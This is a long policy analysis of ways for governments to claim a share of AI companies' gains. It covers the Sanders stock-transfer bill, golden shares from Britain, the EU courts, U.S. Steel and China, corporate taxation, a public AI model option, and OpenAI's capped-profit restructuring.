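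A ruling that a tax on AI stock is a direct tax would end it, because the tax would then have to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable. Two states with ten million people each would have to contribute the same amount, even if companies in one had $100 billion of taxable stock and companies in the other had $1 billion. If the first state paid $50 billion, the second would also owe $50 billion, on stock worth only $1 billion.

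Sanders's drafters call the transfer an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". The label fits in part because only companies that do a certain amount of AI business would owe the tax, and the forced separation is meant to confine it to that business. But the amount owed depends entirely on the company's stock, so a company with $201 million in AI sales would give up a 50% stake, the same as one with $40 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their own version might legally count as an excise but would probably resemble a property tax economically.

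They reply that nobody knows how far the rule extends. They cite Glogower, who describes it as a deliberately ambiguous compromise among the Constitution's framers. He favours reading it narrowly, which would help Sanders, but he would still limit Congress's power to tax. He thinks courts should give less weight to a tax's formal label than to who pays it, on what basis, how heavy the burden is and how Congress passed the law. Courts taking that approach would still have hard questions about a 50% tax on one industry.

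The two constitutional defences are also in tension. Supporters argue that the transfer is not a taking by stressing that shares are a form of wealth much like money. But to show that it is not a direct tax, they have to argue that it falls on business activity and that the shares are only the means of payment. A court could accept both arguments, but challengers could use each against the other.

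A state would avoid the second problem, because the rule on direct taxes binds only Congress. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that California could adopt a version of their tax. The ban on uncompensated takings applies to states too, however. Federal law can also override the charter of a Delaware company, as the Sanders bill would, but California probably could not order Anthropic to create new shares that its Delaware charter does not allow. It might therefore have to accept cash or existing shares.

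## Golden shares that give the state a veto

A golden share would give the state much less than the Sanders bill would. It is usually a single share that pays no dividend, and it lets the state block only specified decisions.

The argument for golden shares is that money can't repair some harms. If an AI company sold control of itself to a hostile government, a public fund with 5% of the shares would collect 5% of the price, but the sale would still happen. A tax couldn't recover technology that had gone abroad either. On this view, the public needs a veto over a few such decisions more than it needs a share of the profits.

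A veto should also cost investors little, but only if the list of actions it covers is short and clear. As an invented example, suppose investors see a 2% chance that they will ever want to do something on the list, and that a refusal would cost them a tenth of the company's value. The expected cost is then 0.2% of the company. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $3 billion, compared with $75 billion for a gift of 5% of the shares. If the list is so vague that the chance of a refusal rises to 40%, the expected cost is $60 billion.

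### How the share works

To create a golden share, a company amends its charter to add a class with only one share, then issues that share to the government. The government normally can't sell it and gets back only a token sum if the company closes. Anthropic's Class T share is similar but privately held, and it carries the power to choose directors instead of a veto. Issuing new shares doesn't dilute the veto or the power to choose directors.

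A good list of decisions subject to veto is closed, so the company needs permission only for the decisions on it. Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer lets the state veto a change of control, a change in the company's name or purpose, the creation or alteration of military programmes, and an end to the supply of spare parts for military aircraft. It also covers training outsiders in military technology, so Brazil can restrict the spread of knowledge as well as the sale of property.

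Some golden shares require the company to get the government's written consent, so an official can block a deal by not answering. Others require the company to announce its plan, which it may carry out unless the government objects before a deadline. Investors should prefer the right to object, because it forces the government to decide in time. Under either arrangement, the government has to hear about the plan early enough to act, which is one reason to combine the share with a board seat.

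The veto may end on a fixed date or when the government gives the share back, or it may last for ever. A fixed date suits a newly privatised company that needs a few years of protection from takeovers. A permanent share makes more sense for a company that builds reactors for nuclear submarines, because the danger of a hostile owner remains.

### Britain's privatised companies

*Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, traces the prominence of golden shares to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s. When Margaret Thatcher's government sold state-owned telephone, energy and defence companies, it often kept one special share in the business. These shares commonly barred any single investor from holding more than 15% of the company.

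Ministers seldom used the shares to block anything. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in the winter of 1987–88, the Treasury could have used its share to outvote every other shareholder, but it allowed the takeover after BP gave assurances about Britoil's business in Scotland. In 1989 ministers gave up their protection of the carmaker Jaguar more than a year early so that Ford could buy it. In 1996, however, they made clear that they would use the government's share in National Power, an electricity generator, to stop a bid from the American utility Southern.

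The Britoil case shows that a government can benefit from a veto without using it, because a buyer will offer concessions to avoid a refusal. This also makes the veto harder for investors to price, since they can see from the list which deals need permission, but not what a minister will ask for in return.

Britain gave up many of its golden shares because it had meant them to be temporary. Those in the regional water companies expired at the end of 1994, and those in the regional electricity companies in March 1995. A wave of takeover bids for the electricity companies followed. Ministers also believed that the threat of a takeover kept managers efficient, and a golden share removed that threat. Regulators could control prices and service through each company's licence, whoever owned it. The government has kept its golden shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, which are both important to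 British defence. No foreign investor may hold more than 15% of the votes in either company.

### Why the European Court accepted Belgium's veto

European Union law protects the free movement of capital between countries. A golden share can restrict that movement even if the rules treat domestic and foreign investors alike, because people are less willing to buy shares in a company when a minister can block their plans. A government may still justify the restriction if it serves an important public interest, such as secure energy supplies, and goes no further than necessary.

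On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice decided three cases. France had required investors to get a minister's approval before their holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine passed a tenth, a fifth or a third, and the minister could also oppose the sale of certain assets. The court agreed that France could protect its oil supply in a crisis, but it ruled against the scheme because the decree didn't state when the minister would refuse, so investors could not tell in advance whether they would get approval. The court also ruled against Portugal, which had capped foreign ownership of some privatised companies and required approval for large holdings in others.

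Belgium won. It had golden shares in the gas company Distrigaz and in SNTC, which ran pipelines, and the court found several safeguards in the scheme:

- The companies didn't need prior approval. The minister had to step in and object, within strict time limits.
- The veto covered specific decisions about strategic assets, such as the pipeline network, and not who owned the shares.
- The minister could object only if the decision threatened the country's energy policy.
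- The minister had to give written reasons, and a court could review them.

Britain lost a case in 2003 over its golden share in the airport operator BAA. It argued that the share fell under ordinary company law, since any private owner could write similar terms into a company's articles. The judges replied that the state had used its public powers to put the terms there. Britain had offered no public-interest defence, and it gave up the share. The Netherlands, Germany and Portugal lost later cases.

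These rulings don't bind the United States, but they give a useful standard. The Belgian veto was limited enough that an investor could read the rules and predict most of the minister's decisions. According to ECGI, governments across Europe and beyond are now returning to golden shares, driven by industrial policy and concern about economic security.

### The U.S. Steel share

The American government got its first golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the takeover that January on national security grounds. President Trump reopened the case, and his order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, kept the ban in place unless the companies signed a security agreement and kept to it. According to U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the agreement included about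 $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a golden share.

U.S. Steel created one share of Class G preferred stock for the purpose. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. The share carries no claim on profits, but its holder appoints one director and must consent to certain decisions. TribLive lists them:

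- cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- changing U.S. Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling its plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign suppliers

Most of these are clear. The last is much less so, because a steelmaker takes decisions about labour and suppliers every week.

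#### Who holds the veto

Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel said in their press release at the closing, *Nippon Steel Corporation and U. S. Steel Finalize Historic Partnership*, that the share would go to the government. But while Trump is president, the charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee", Spotlight PA (2025) reported. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House said the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but under the charter's wording the next president would not personally hold the veto.

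In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) told the company that he held the share. He chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. Each keeps his role while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies' agreement calls for an independent director, and Shapiro is independent of U.S. Steel but not of the president.

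#### Granite City

The administration used the veto within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, eliminating 800 jobs. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that the administration refused to allow the closure and the company complied. In December the company said it would restart a blast furnace there to meet customer demand. This may mean the plant was worth keeping, but a company that can't close a plant also has more reason to find work for it.

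The share did what Trump had promised for the people of Granite City, but it cost investors more than the usual argument for golden shares suggests. If keeping each of the 800 workers costs $100,000 a year and their work brings in nothing, the total is $80 million a year. Continued indefinitely, that cost would be worth about $800 million today at a 10% discount rate, or more than 5% of what Nippon Steel paid. This is close to the worst case, since it ignores what the workers produce. But a veto over plant closures affects the ordinary running of the business, so it can cost as much as a real stake in the company, while a veto over moving the headquarters may never cost anything.

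Fortune (2025) reported warnings that investors may now have to allow for political risk. Less visibly, the veto over investment cuts covers U.S. Steel's promised spending while the company has large projects under way, such as the new hot strip mill in Pennsylvania that its chief executive, Burritt (2026), described to members of Congress.

#### Is the American version well designed?

The *Harvard Law Review* article argues that the share is lawful and useful. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security and may attach conditions. The president decides what counts as a threat, and courts can't review that finding. They can review the conditions, but the law gives the government wide freedom to set them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the only binding decision on the limits of these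 powers, a federal appeals court required the government to tell a company about the action against it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The article finds no sign that the U.S. Steel process failed to meet these requirements.

It also argues that a veto is more flexible than the fixed rules in most CFIUS agreements. A rule against closing plants would apply even if a closure made sense for everyone, while a company facing a veto can try to persuade the government to allow the closure. This flexibility is an advantage, but it depends on the same discretion that the European judges objected to in France. U.S. Steel must get the government's written consent, and the published terms neither state when the government may refuse nor require it to give reasons. The full security agreement is confidential and may contain limits that outsiders can't see, but judged only on its published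 terms, the share would do poorly under the Belgian standard.

Two of the article's other arguments are weaker. The first is that companies agree to such terms, but Nippon Steel would have lost the takeover if it had refused. The second suggests that the share makes the company something like the government's agent, with a duty of loyalty to it. But a veto only lets its holder stop directors from acting, and does not change whom they owe their duties to. The article accepts that golden shares will rarely be the right solution, because a very dangerous takeover needs a ban, and the prospect of years of government involvement might deter the buyer in a harmless one.

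Enforcement is uncertain too. Trump's order allows the takeover only while the companies comply, so a serious breach could in principle make Nippon Steel's ownership unlawful. But forcing the sale of a $15 billion company because it closed one plant would be an extreme response. The veto works best when the owner has other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

### China's special management shares

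The Chinese state uses small shareholdings to get influence over what technology companies publish. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* describes these holdings as "golden shares" that give the Communist Party special voting power and vetoes. Chinese officials call them special management shares. Unlike most golden shares, they are ordinary stakes of about 1% with extra rights.

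In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan, or $1.5 million, for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company. Weibo told shareholders that the investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fund-raising. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and also got one of three board seats. ByteDance owns TikTok, which has said the stake has no bearing on its business outside China.

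The state bought shares in the subsidiaries that hold the Chinese licences rather than in the parent companies that foreign investors own. This puts the veto close to the activity officials care about and leaves the rest of the group formally untouched. A director who attends meetings can also influence decisions long before a vote.

The extra control that the shares give the state is difficult to measure, because Chinese regulators could already order a company to remove a post, fine it or withdraw its licence. A company may therefore obey the state's director mainly out of fear of the regulator. Still, the Weibo terms are a warning for anyone who drafts a veto over an AI company, because the two words "content decisions" cover almost the whole product of a social media company. A similar term for a chatbot would let a government decide what the chatbot may tell its users.

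### An illustration: a golden share in an AI company

Suppose a government wanted one golden share in a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, with a veto over four decisions. The terms below are an illustration, not anyone's proposal.

| Decision | When the company would need permission | What the veto would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign control | A foreign investor would get more than 15% of the votes or the right to choose a director | Influence through loans, supplies or large contracts |
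| Relocation | The legal home, the headquarters or most of the research staff would leave the country | Researchers who leave one by one to join a foreign rival |
| Transfer of model weights | An outsider would get a copy that it could run without the company's supervision | Theft, and rivals who train their own models on the answers |
| Sale of computing sites | The company would give up sites with more than a tenth of its computing power | Selling the use of those sites to foreign customers |

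The foreign-control clause has to fit the company's share classes. At Anthropic, a foreign buyer could acquire every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote. A change in who belongs to Founder LLC or in who chooses the trustees could matter more, so the clause would have to cover both changes.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Transfers of weights are harder to control than the sale of a factory, because a company can hand over a copy and keep the original. A clause restricting these transfers would also need exceptions for normal business. For example, some of Anthropic's customers use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and a ban on placing weights in anyone else's data centre would cut them off. Anthropic's trust gets only advance notice of some weight transfers,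 while the holder of a golden share could block them.

A veto over selling computing sites might cover little if the company rents most of its computers. The clause would then have to cover giving up a lease or transferring a supply contract. It should also apply to subsidiaries, since a company could otherwise move its model weights or leases into a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary.

### Which decisions can go on a list?

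A lawyer can describe all four events in the illustration in advance. They are rare and documented, and the company normally knows about them months ahead. The list should also include mergers and conversions, as it should for a supermajority lock.

The release of a dangerous model is much harder to list. A company may release several models a year, and it learns how dangerous each one is only by testing it. If every release needed consent, the government would be supervising the company's main business. A narrower clause could cover only models that cross a stated danger threshold. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 crossed the company's own high-risk threshold for cyber capability, according to scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake*. A golden share could let the government veto the release of such a model. But the company writes its own thresholds, so the veto would also have to cover changes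 to them, and the government would need experts who could check the tests.

A veto also can't prevent neglect. The government can block the closure of a safety team if that is on the list of decisions needing its approval, but it can't use a veto to make the team good at its work. Poor security, rushed testing and a slow loss of careful staff may never involve a decision that needs approval. A regulator is better than a golden share for these problems because it can inspect the company and order changes.

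### Proposals, and the powers governments already have

The best-known American proposals for AI companies in 2026 do not include a narrow veto. Altman's 5% offer is about money, and the Sanders bill combines money with half of the votes. Wu (2026) asks in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. A golden share would strengthen oversight without redistributing the gains.

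People use the term "golden share" loosely, which makes the debate harder to follow. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* applies it to partial equity stakes and argues that government ownership of important technology companies leads to stagnation and favouritism. The history behind that argument is relevant to Altman's and Sanders's plans, but it is weaker evidence against a single share that carries no claim on profits and gives the state a veto over four listed decisions.

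A government can also discourage a specific decision without holding a veto over it, as the US government's deal with Intel shows. In 2025 it bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker and received a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel loses majority control of its chip factories, SAN reports. Intel can still sell the factories, but doing so could dilute its other shareholders. An AI company could issue a similar warrant that the government could use only if the company moved abroad. The company would still be free to move, so this approach suits decisions that would harm the public but not be catastrophic.

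Most proposals for a state veto over model releases rely on regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, in which an evaluator would test models but could not block their release. It contrasts this with a framework that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. Such a law would cover all current and future developers, while a golden share binds only the company that issued it.

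The US government has already restricted the release of AI models without owning shares in the companies that make them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards, then lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports that Anthropic had to block all access to the models in the meantime. This may be because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 to only about twenty approved partners after just a request from the White House. These cases fit the prediction in *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the US government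 will gain control of AI laboratories through many policies rather than by taking them over.

Existing law covers the four decisions in the illustration unevenly. CFIUS can stop a foreign takeover, and it can review some minority investments that come with a board seat or access to technical secrets. Export controls can cover model weights, but they are easy to change. The Biden administration issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. A permanent golden share would outlast such policy changes, although each new government could decide to approve everything.

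Neither law would normally stop an AI company from selling its data centres to another American company or moving its headquarters within the country. A golden share would add the most power over these decisions, but they are also the least dangerous on the list. A state may also be able to prevent relocation without a share. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, California's attorney general obtained a commitment that the company would stay in the state, and Delaware's obtained advance notice of major changes to its governance. Both used their authority over charities, which they had because a non-profit controlled OpenAI.

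If the government still wanted a golden share in OpenAI or Anthropic, it could not get one as it did in U.S. Steel, where a foreign buyer needed its approval. No foreign buyer is taking over either company. The government could instead ask for the share in return for public support, as it might with warrants. Congress could also require every large AI company to issue one. That would again raise the question of an unlawful taking, but the companies would lose far less than under the Sanders bill, particularly if Congress copied Belgium's rules on deadlines, written reasons and court review.

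## Taxing profits or building public AI instead of owning companies

Public ownership of an AI company requires either the company's consent or a new law that courts might strike down. The federal corporate income tax already gives the American government a claim on company profits without either. It takes 21% of taxable profit, and the Treasury collects it without owning shares, choosing directors or valuing the company.

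Some critics of public ownership would build on this tax. Others want governments to develop their own AI models, or to stay out of AI companies so that competition can work.

### The claim the Treasury already has

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) cites the economist Dean Baker's description of the corporate tax as a partnership. The government takes 21% of a company's profits, and when the company loses money, the government bears part of the loss by letting the company deduct it from later profits.

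Corporate tax can bring in more public money than a sizeable stake would. If Anthropic made a taxable profit of $100 billion, the Treasury would get $21 billion and shareholders would have a claim on the other $79 billion. Even if the company paid all of that out in dividends, a public fund would need almost 27% of the shares to receive as much as the Treasury. A 5% stake would bring in at most $4 billion.

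Corporate tax also covers companies that don't exist yet. If researchers leave a laboratory to found a rival, the laboratory's windfall clause doesn't bind the new company, but the company will owe corporate tax once it has taxable profits. The Sanders bill would also cover new AI companies once their AI sales passed its threshold. Unlike corporate tax, it would not cover an insurer that used AI to halve its costs.

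If AI profits turn out to be enormous, Congress can raise the corporate tax rate by an ordinary vote, and nobody has to renegotiate a contract or amend a charter. It can cut the rate just as easily, as it did in 2017, from 35% to 21%. ITEP, an American tax research group, points out that public pressure over the disruption and fortunes of the railway age led to the corporate and personal income taxes. But lawmakers were slow to act, which is an argument for securing a public claim before the profits arrive.

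Economic theory also favours taxing exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return, which investors need in order to invest, from rents, which are any return above that. If investors would build a data centre for a 10% return and it earns 30%, the government can tax the extra 20 percentage points heavily and they will still build it. An AI company with few rivals might earn very large rents. Rents are hard to identify, though, because a high return may only be what made a risky investment worthwhile. Korinek had an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council at the time, according to the editor's note on *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood's article based on the paper.

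### Why AI companies pay so little tax

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. The big technology companies behind the AI boom are very profitable but pay far less than the 21% statutory rate. He cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon.

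Companies can deduct losses from their taxable profits in later years. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. If its tax accounts show the same loss, deducting it from later profits would save xAI about $1.3 billion in tax.

Deductions for investment matter even more while companies are building data centres. Suppose a company has $50 billion of profit before deductions and spends $50 billion on chips. If it can deduct the full cost at once, it owes no tax on its profits that year. It can't deduct the same chips again later, so the tax is only delayed, but a company that spends more every year can keep delaying it. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* reports that American companies' pre-tax earnings recently grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, while taxes on profits collapsed,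 partly because of more generous write-offs. Korinek and Lockwood add that a company that borrows to invest can also deduct the interest, and the two deductions together can turn the tax into a subsidy.

Companies can also move profits abroad. A multinational can give a subsidiary in a low-tax country the rights to its software, then have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. An AI model suits this well because its value lies in files and legal rights rather than a factory. A shareholder in the parent company owns part of the whole group's profit, wherever it is recorded. The share tax proposed by Bearer-Friend and Polcz would therefore give the public a claim that didn't depend on the tax accounts. In a passage that Avi-Yonah quotes, they say it would stop companies from reporting huge profits to shareholders and none to the tax authorities, but companies could still do that because the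 ordinary corporate tax would remain.

But an American fund that holds shares in American AI companies would do nothing for other countries. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that countries that don't lead in AI could lose corporate tax revenue if a few highly automated multinationals earn most of the profits. A country without an AI company of its own can still tax what its residents spend on AI services.

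Gains that stay in share prices are the hardest for a profits tax to reach. Anthropic's founders have gained some $140 billion on paper, and they owe no federal income tax on this until they sell. When they do, the top rate on long-term gains is 20%, compared with 37% on wages. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* estimates that taxing long-term gains at the same rates as wages would raise $100 billion or more a year. Even OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. A higher rate would still collect nothing from an owner who never sells, which is the best argument for Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal that the government collect stock when the wealth is in stock.

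#### A tax paid in non-voting shares

Baker would combine the two approaches. In a post for CEPR, a progressive think tank, he rejects an AI wealth fund because it would give President Trump more power over the industry. He would instead replace the corporate tax with non-voting shares in every corporation, setting the government's stake at whatever tax rate Congress wants to charge. At today's rate, the government would own 21% of each company. It would get the same dividends and share buybacks as other owners, so companies would have no corporate tax to avoid.

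The weak point of this plan is timing, because a company owes tax when it reports a taxable profit but owes a dividend only when its board decides to pay one. Avi-Yonah raises this problem against the Bearer-Friend and Polcz plan. Selling shares for cash instead of waiting for dividends would shrink the government's stake. The government could collect more shares every year, but that would be strange in a year without profits and might eventually dilute the private owners to nothing.

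Bearer-Friend says in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* that he wants the share tax in addition to the corporate tax.

#### If AI replaces many workers

According to RAND, about two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. RAND modelled a 10% fall in employment, assuming the displaced workers found no new jobs. Even when a few AI firms charged monopoly prices and earned large profits, revenue from business taxes rose by only 0.2% of GDP, while revenue from labour taxes fell by 1.5%. If competition pushed AI prices down instead, corporate tax receipts would shrink. Profit taxes at present rates would therefore not replace the lost labour taxes, though a stake in the AI companies would also lose value if competition destroyed their profits.

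Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation from wages to consumer spending as AI displaces workers. They also examine a later stage in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything, so that even a tax on spending collects little and the government has to tax the capital itself. A higher tax gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Altman's 2021 plan for a yearly 2.5% tax paid in shares is similar, so at that extreme the choice between taxing AI companies and owning them matters much less. Until then, Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because the shares would probably be worth most in a future where taxes on wages failed.

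Taxing AI companies does not let the public decide what they build. Supporters of a tax would leave that to regulators, and so would the sceptics whose views Peter Coy of the New York Times summarises in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. The sceptics note that owning shares would not stop an AI system from inventing a superbug. Avi-Yonah thinks control is the main reason to want a public stake, and finds the limited votes in the Bearer-Friend and Polcz plan too weak. He would add a golden share, and suggests that the government may have to treat AI companies as public utilities, whose prices and conduct American regulators have supervised since the late nineteenth century.

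### A public model instead of half of a private one

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, would use separate policies to raise money and to influence the technology. They would raise money with taxes, such as one on the energy that data centres use or on each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. To influence the technology, they propose an "AI Public Option", in which a federal or state government would build and run its own models through public institutions under democratic control. Private companies would still operate, but to win customers they would have to offer something at least as good as the public model.

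Sanders and Schneier's example is Apertus, a language model built by researchers at Swiss universities. The team trained it on appropriately licensed data, using existing Swiss public supercomputers that run on renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they think it does far better on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, including copyright.

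Apertus shows that a public institution can build a language model, but not yet that a public model can change how private companies behave. That depends on whether customers would switch. A school that wants help with letters and lesson plans may be content with a modest model, and a private seller would then have to match its price and privacy terms. A bank searching its software for security flaws will want the most capable model available. A public model would therefore put the least pressure on the frontier models that are the main concern.

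A government could try to build AI as capable as the leading companies' models, but it would be very expensive. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $21 billion, or more than $80 billion a year. According to the estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Americans spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models, so a 10% tax on all of it would raise at most $70 billion. Lockwood and other economists would tax only personal use, to avoid discouraging businesses from using AI productively, but this would raise much less.

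Unlike shares, a public model would keep an AI service available on public terms whatever the private companies decide. Courts and hospitals could rely on it, and officials would learn firsthand how the technology works. Sanders and Schneier distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", a slogan technology companies often use to sell governments infrastructure that those governments may not control.

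The plan affects the profits and decisions of private companies only through the taxes and regulation that accompany it. If it forced prices down, users would gain directly but the Treasury would have less profit to tax. Supporters of ownership can also argue that the two ideas are compatible. Kalash would put the returns from small public stakes in a fund that could pay for public computing power and access to AI in schools. Sanders and Schneier don't oppose stakes outright, but they worry that a government with shares would start protecting the companies' profits.

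### Keeping the state out of the market

The American Action Forum notes that AI companies overtake one another quickly and that private investors can move their money when a better product appears. But it expects a government shareholder to favour the companies it has already chosen and to come under pressure to put more public money into winners and losers alike. The government's directors might also use a company for political aims, and business customers might buy a model because the White House favoured its developer.

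Several senators have similar worries. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes Republican Mike Rounds, who fears being tied to one company when a better one comes along. Democrat Tim Kaine, who is open to discussing the idea, says rival bidders already suspect that the Defense Department favours companies it has a stake in.

These objections apply most strongly to a negotiated deal with one or two companies. The Sanders bill would take the same percentage stake in every AI company above its sales threshold, so officials would not choose which companies to favor. But the government would then own part of competing companies, which could weaken competition. The Clayton Act, an American competition law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The American Action Forum points out that the government could appoint different people to rival boards while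 still owning part of each company. The bill bans using votes to coordinate competitors, but directors appointed by the same owner may compete less fiercely without being told to.

If the government bought shares instead of taxing companies in stock, it might also overpay. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, reports warnings from economists on the left and right that a country running a deficit would have to borrow for such a fund. Baker, who believes AI shares are in a bubble, adds that public purchases would push prices up further and help billionaires cash out. A tax paid in stock avoids both problems because the government gets the shares without buying them.

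The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, blames the Trump administration for making such plans respectable. In its view, Republicans who tolerated the administration's stakes in companies as dealmaking opened the way for Sanders to seek control of company boards.

Leaving ownership to private investors would preserve their freedom to pull their money out of a failing company and the pressure on every company to cut prices, both of which public stakes might weaken. It would not by itself give anything to people who lose their jobs, and the American Action Forum's article offers no other way to share the gains. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, would respond by breaking up the big technology companies and giving people more control of their data, though he is more open to a sovereign wealth fund than to direct government ownership.

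Supporters of public ownership reply that AI was never a free market. Baker points out that patents and copyrights are government-granted monopolies, so the state already favours some industries. The Nation (2026) cites Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel as companies that public bodies own in part or in full. The first two are good evidence that public shareholders can coexist with commercial competition, but British Steel is a poor example because the British government stepped in to save its furnaces from closure in 2025, and the American Action Forum fears that a state owner will keep funding failing companies.

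### Four disputed questions

Supporters and critics of public ownership divide on four questions:

- **Does a public claim survive repeated fund-raising?** New shares can dilute a public shareholding but not a tax. A tax is exposed to lobbying for deductions and lower rates, and a public model to every budget.
- **Does a public claim discourage investment?** Korinek and Lockwood think a government could tax rents heavily without putting investors off. The American Action Forum expects public stakes to slow innovation.
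- **Can a government own a company and regulate it fairly?** Bearer-Friend and Polcz would rely on an independent commission. Sanders and Schneier expect ownership to give the companies more influence over the government.
- **How much money would reach whom?** The gains might go to AI laboratories, to businesses that use their models, or to customers through lower prices. A stake in the laboratories captures only the first of these, and only for the country or group that holds it.

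## Whether a claim survives repeated fund-raising

OpenAI has rebuilt its structure twice, each time to raise money it could not attract under the old one. In 2015 a charity had the only claim on the organisation. By late 2026 that charity's claim on the profits had shrunk to a stake of roughly 22% in a $1.25 trillion company, but it still appointed every director.

### From donations to a profit cap

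OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners and so no shares to sell, so OpenAI depended on gifts. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

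In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the charity's control and offered investors a capped return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the charity. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they would be taking less risk.

The cap put the charity last in line. Before it was sure of receiving the excess, the company might have to pay its investors as much as:

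C = m₁I₁ + m₂I₂ + m₃I₃ + …

Here I is the money raised in each round and m is the cap on investors' returns for that round, as a multiple of what they put in. Suppose a company raises $100 million with returns capped at 100 times, then $10 billion capped at 10 times, then $40 billion capped at 5 times. The maximum payout to investors grows from $10 billion to $110 billion and then to $310 billion. The charity has the same right as before, but the company must now earn 31 times as much before the charity can count on any money. Under a profit cap, new rounds therefore dilute the charity's claim in a way that a list of shareholders would not show.

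The press reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years.

### The board crisis and the plan to end the charity's control

The charity's directors used their power in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Investors had no vote. Altman returned five days later, after more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The charity kept its legal control of the company, but three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats to new directors.

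The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors who together put in more than $6 billion in October 2024 could then reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made $22.5 billion conditional on the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Microsoft also had to agree, because it had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, The Decoder notes.

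In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. The charity would receive shares and spend its money on philanthropy. Not for Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employees helped to organise, pointed out that the plan gave the charity no explicit role in AI safety or security.

The plan would also have required putting a price on control. Buyers usually pay more per share for a controlling stake than for a small one, and the difference is called a control premium. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen put the charity's premium at $30 billion or more. A day after he made the estimate, a funding round valued OpenAI at $157 billion. By his estimate, control alone would have been worth at least 19% of that valuation.

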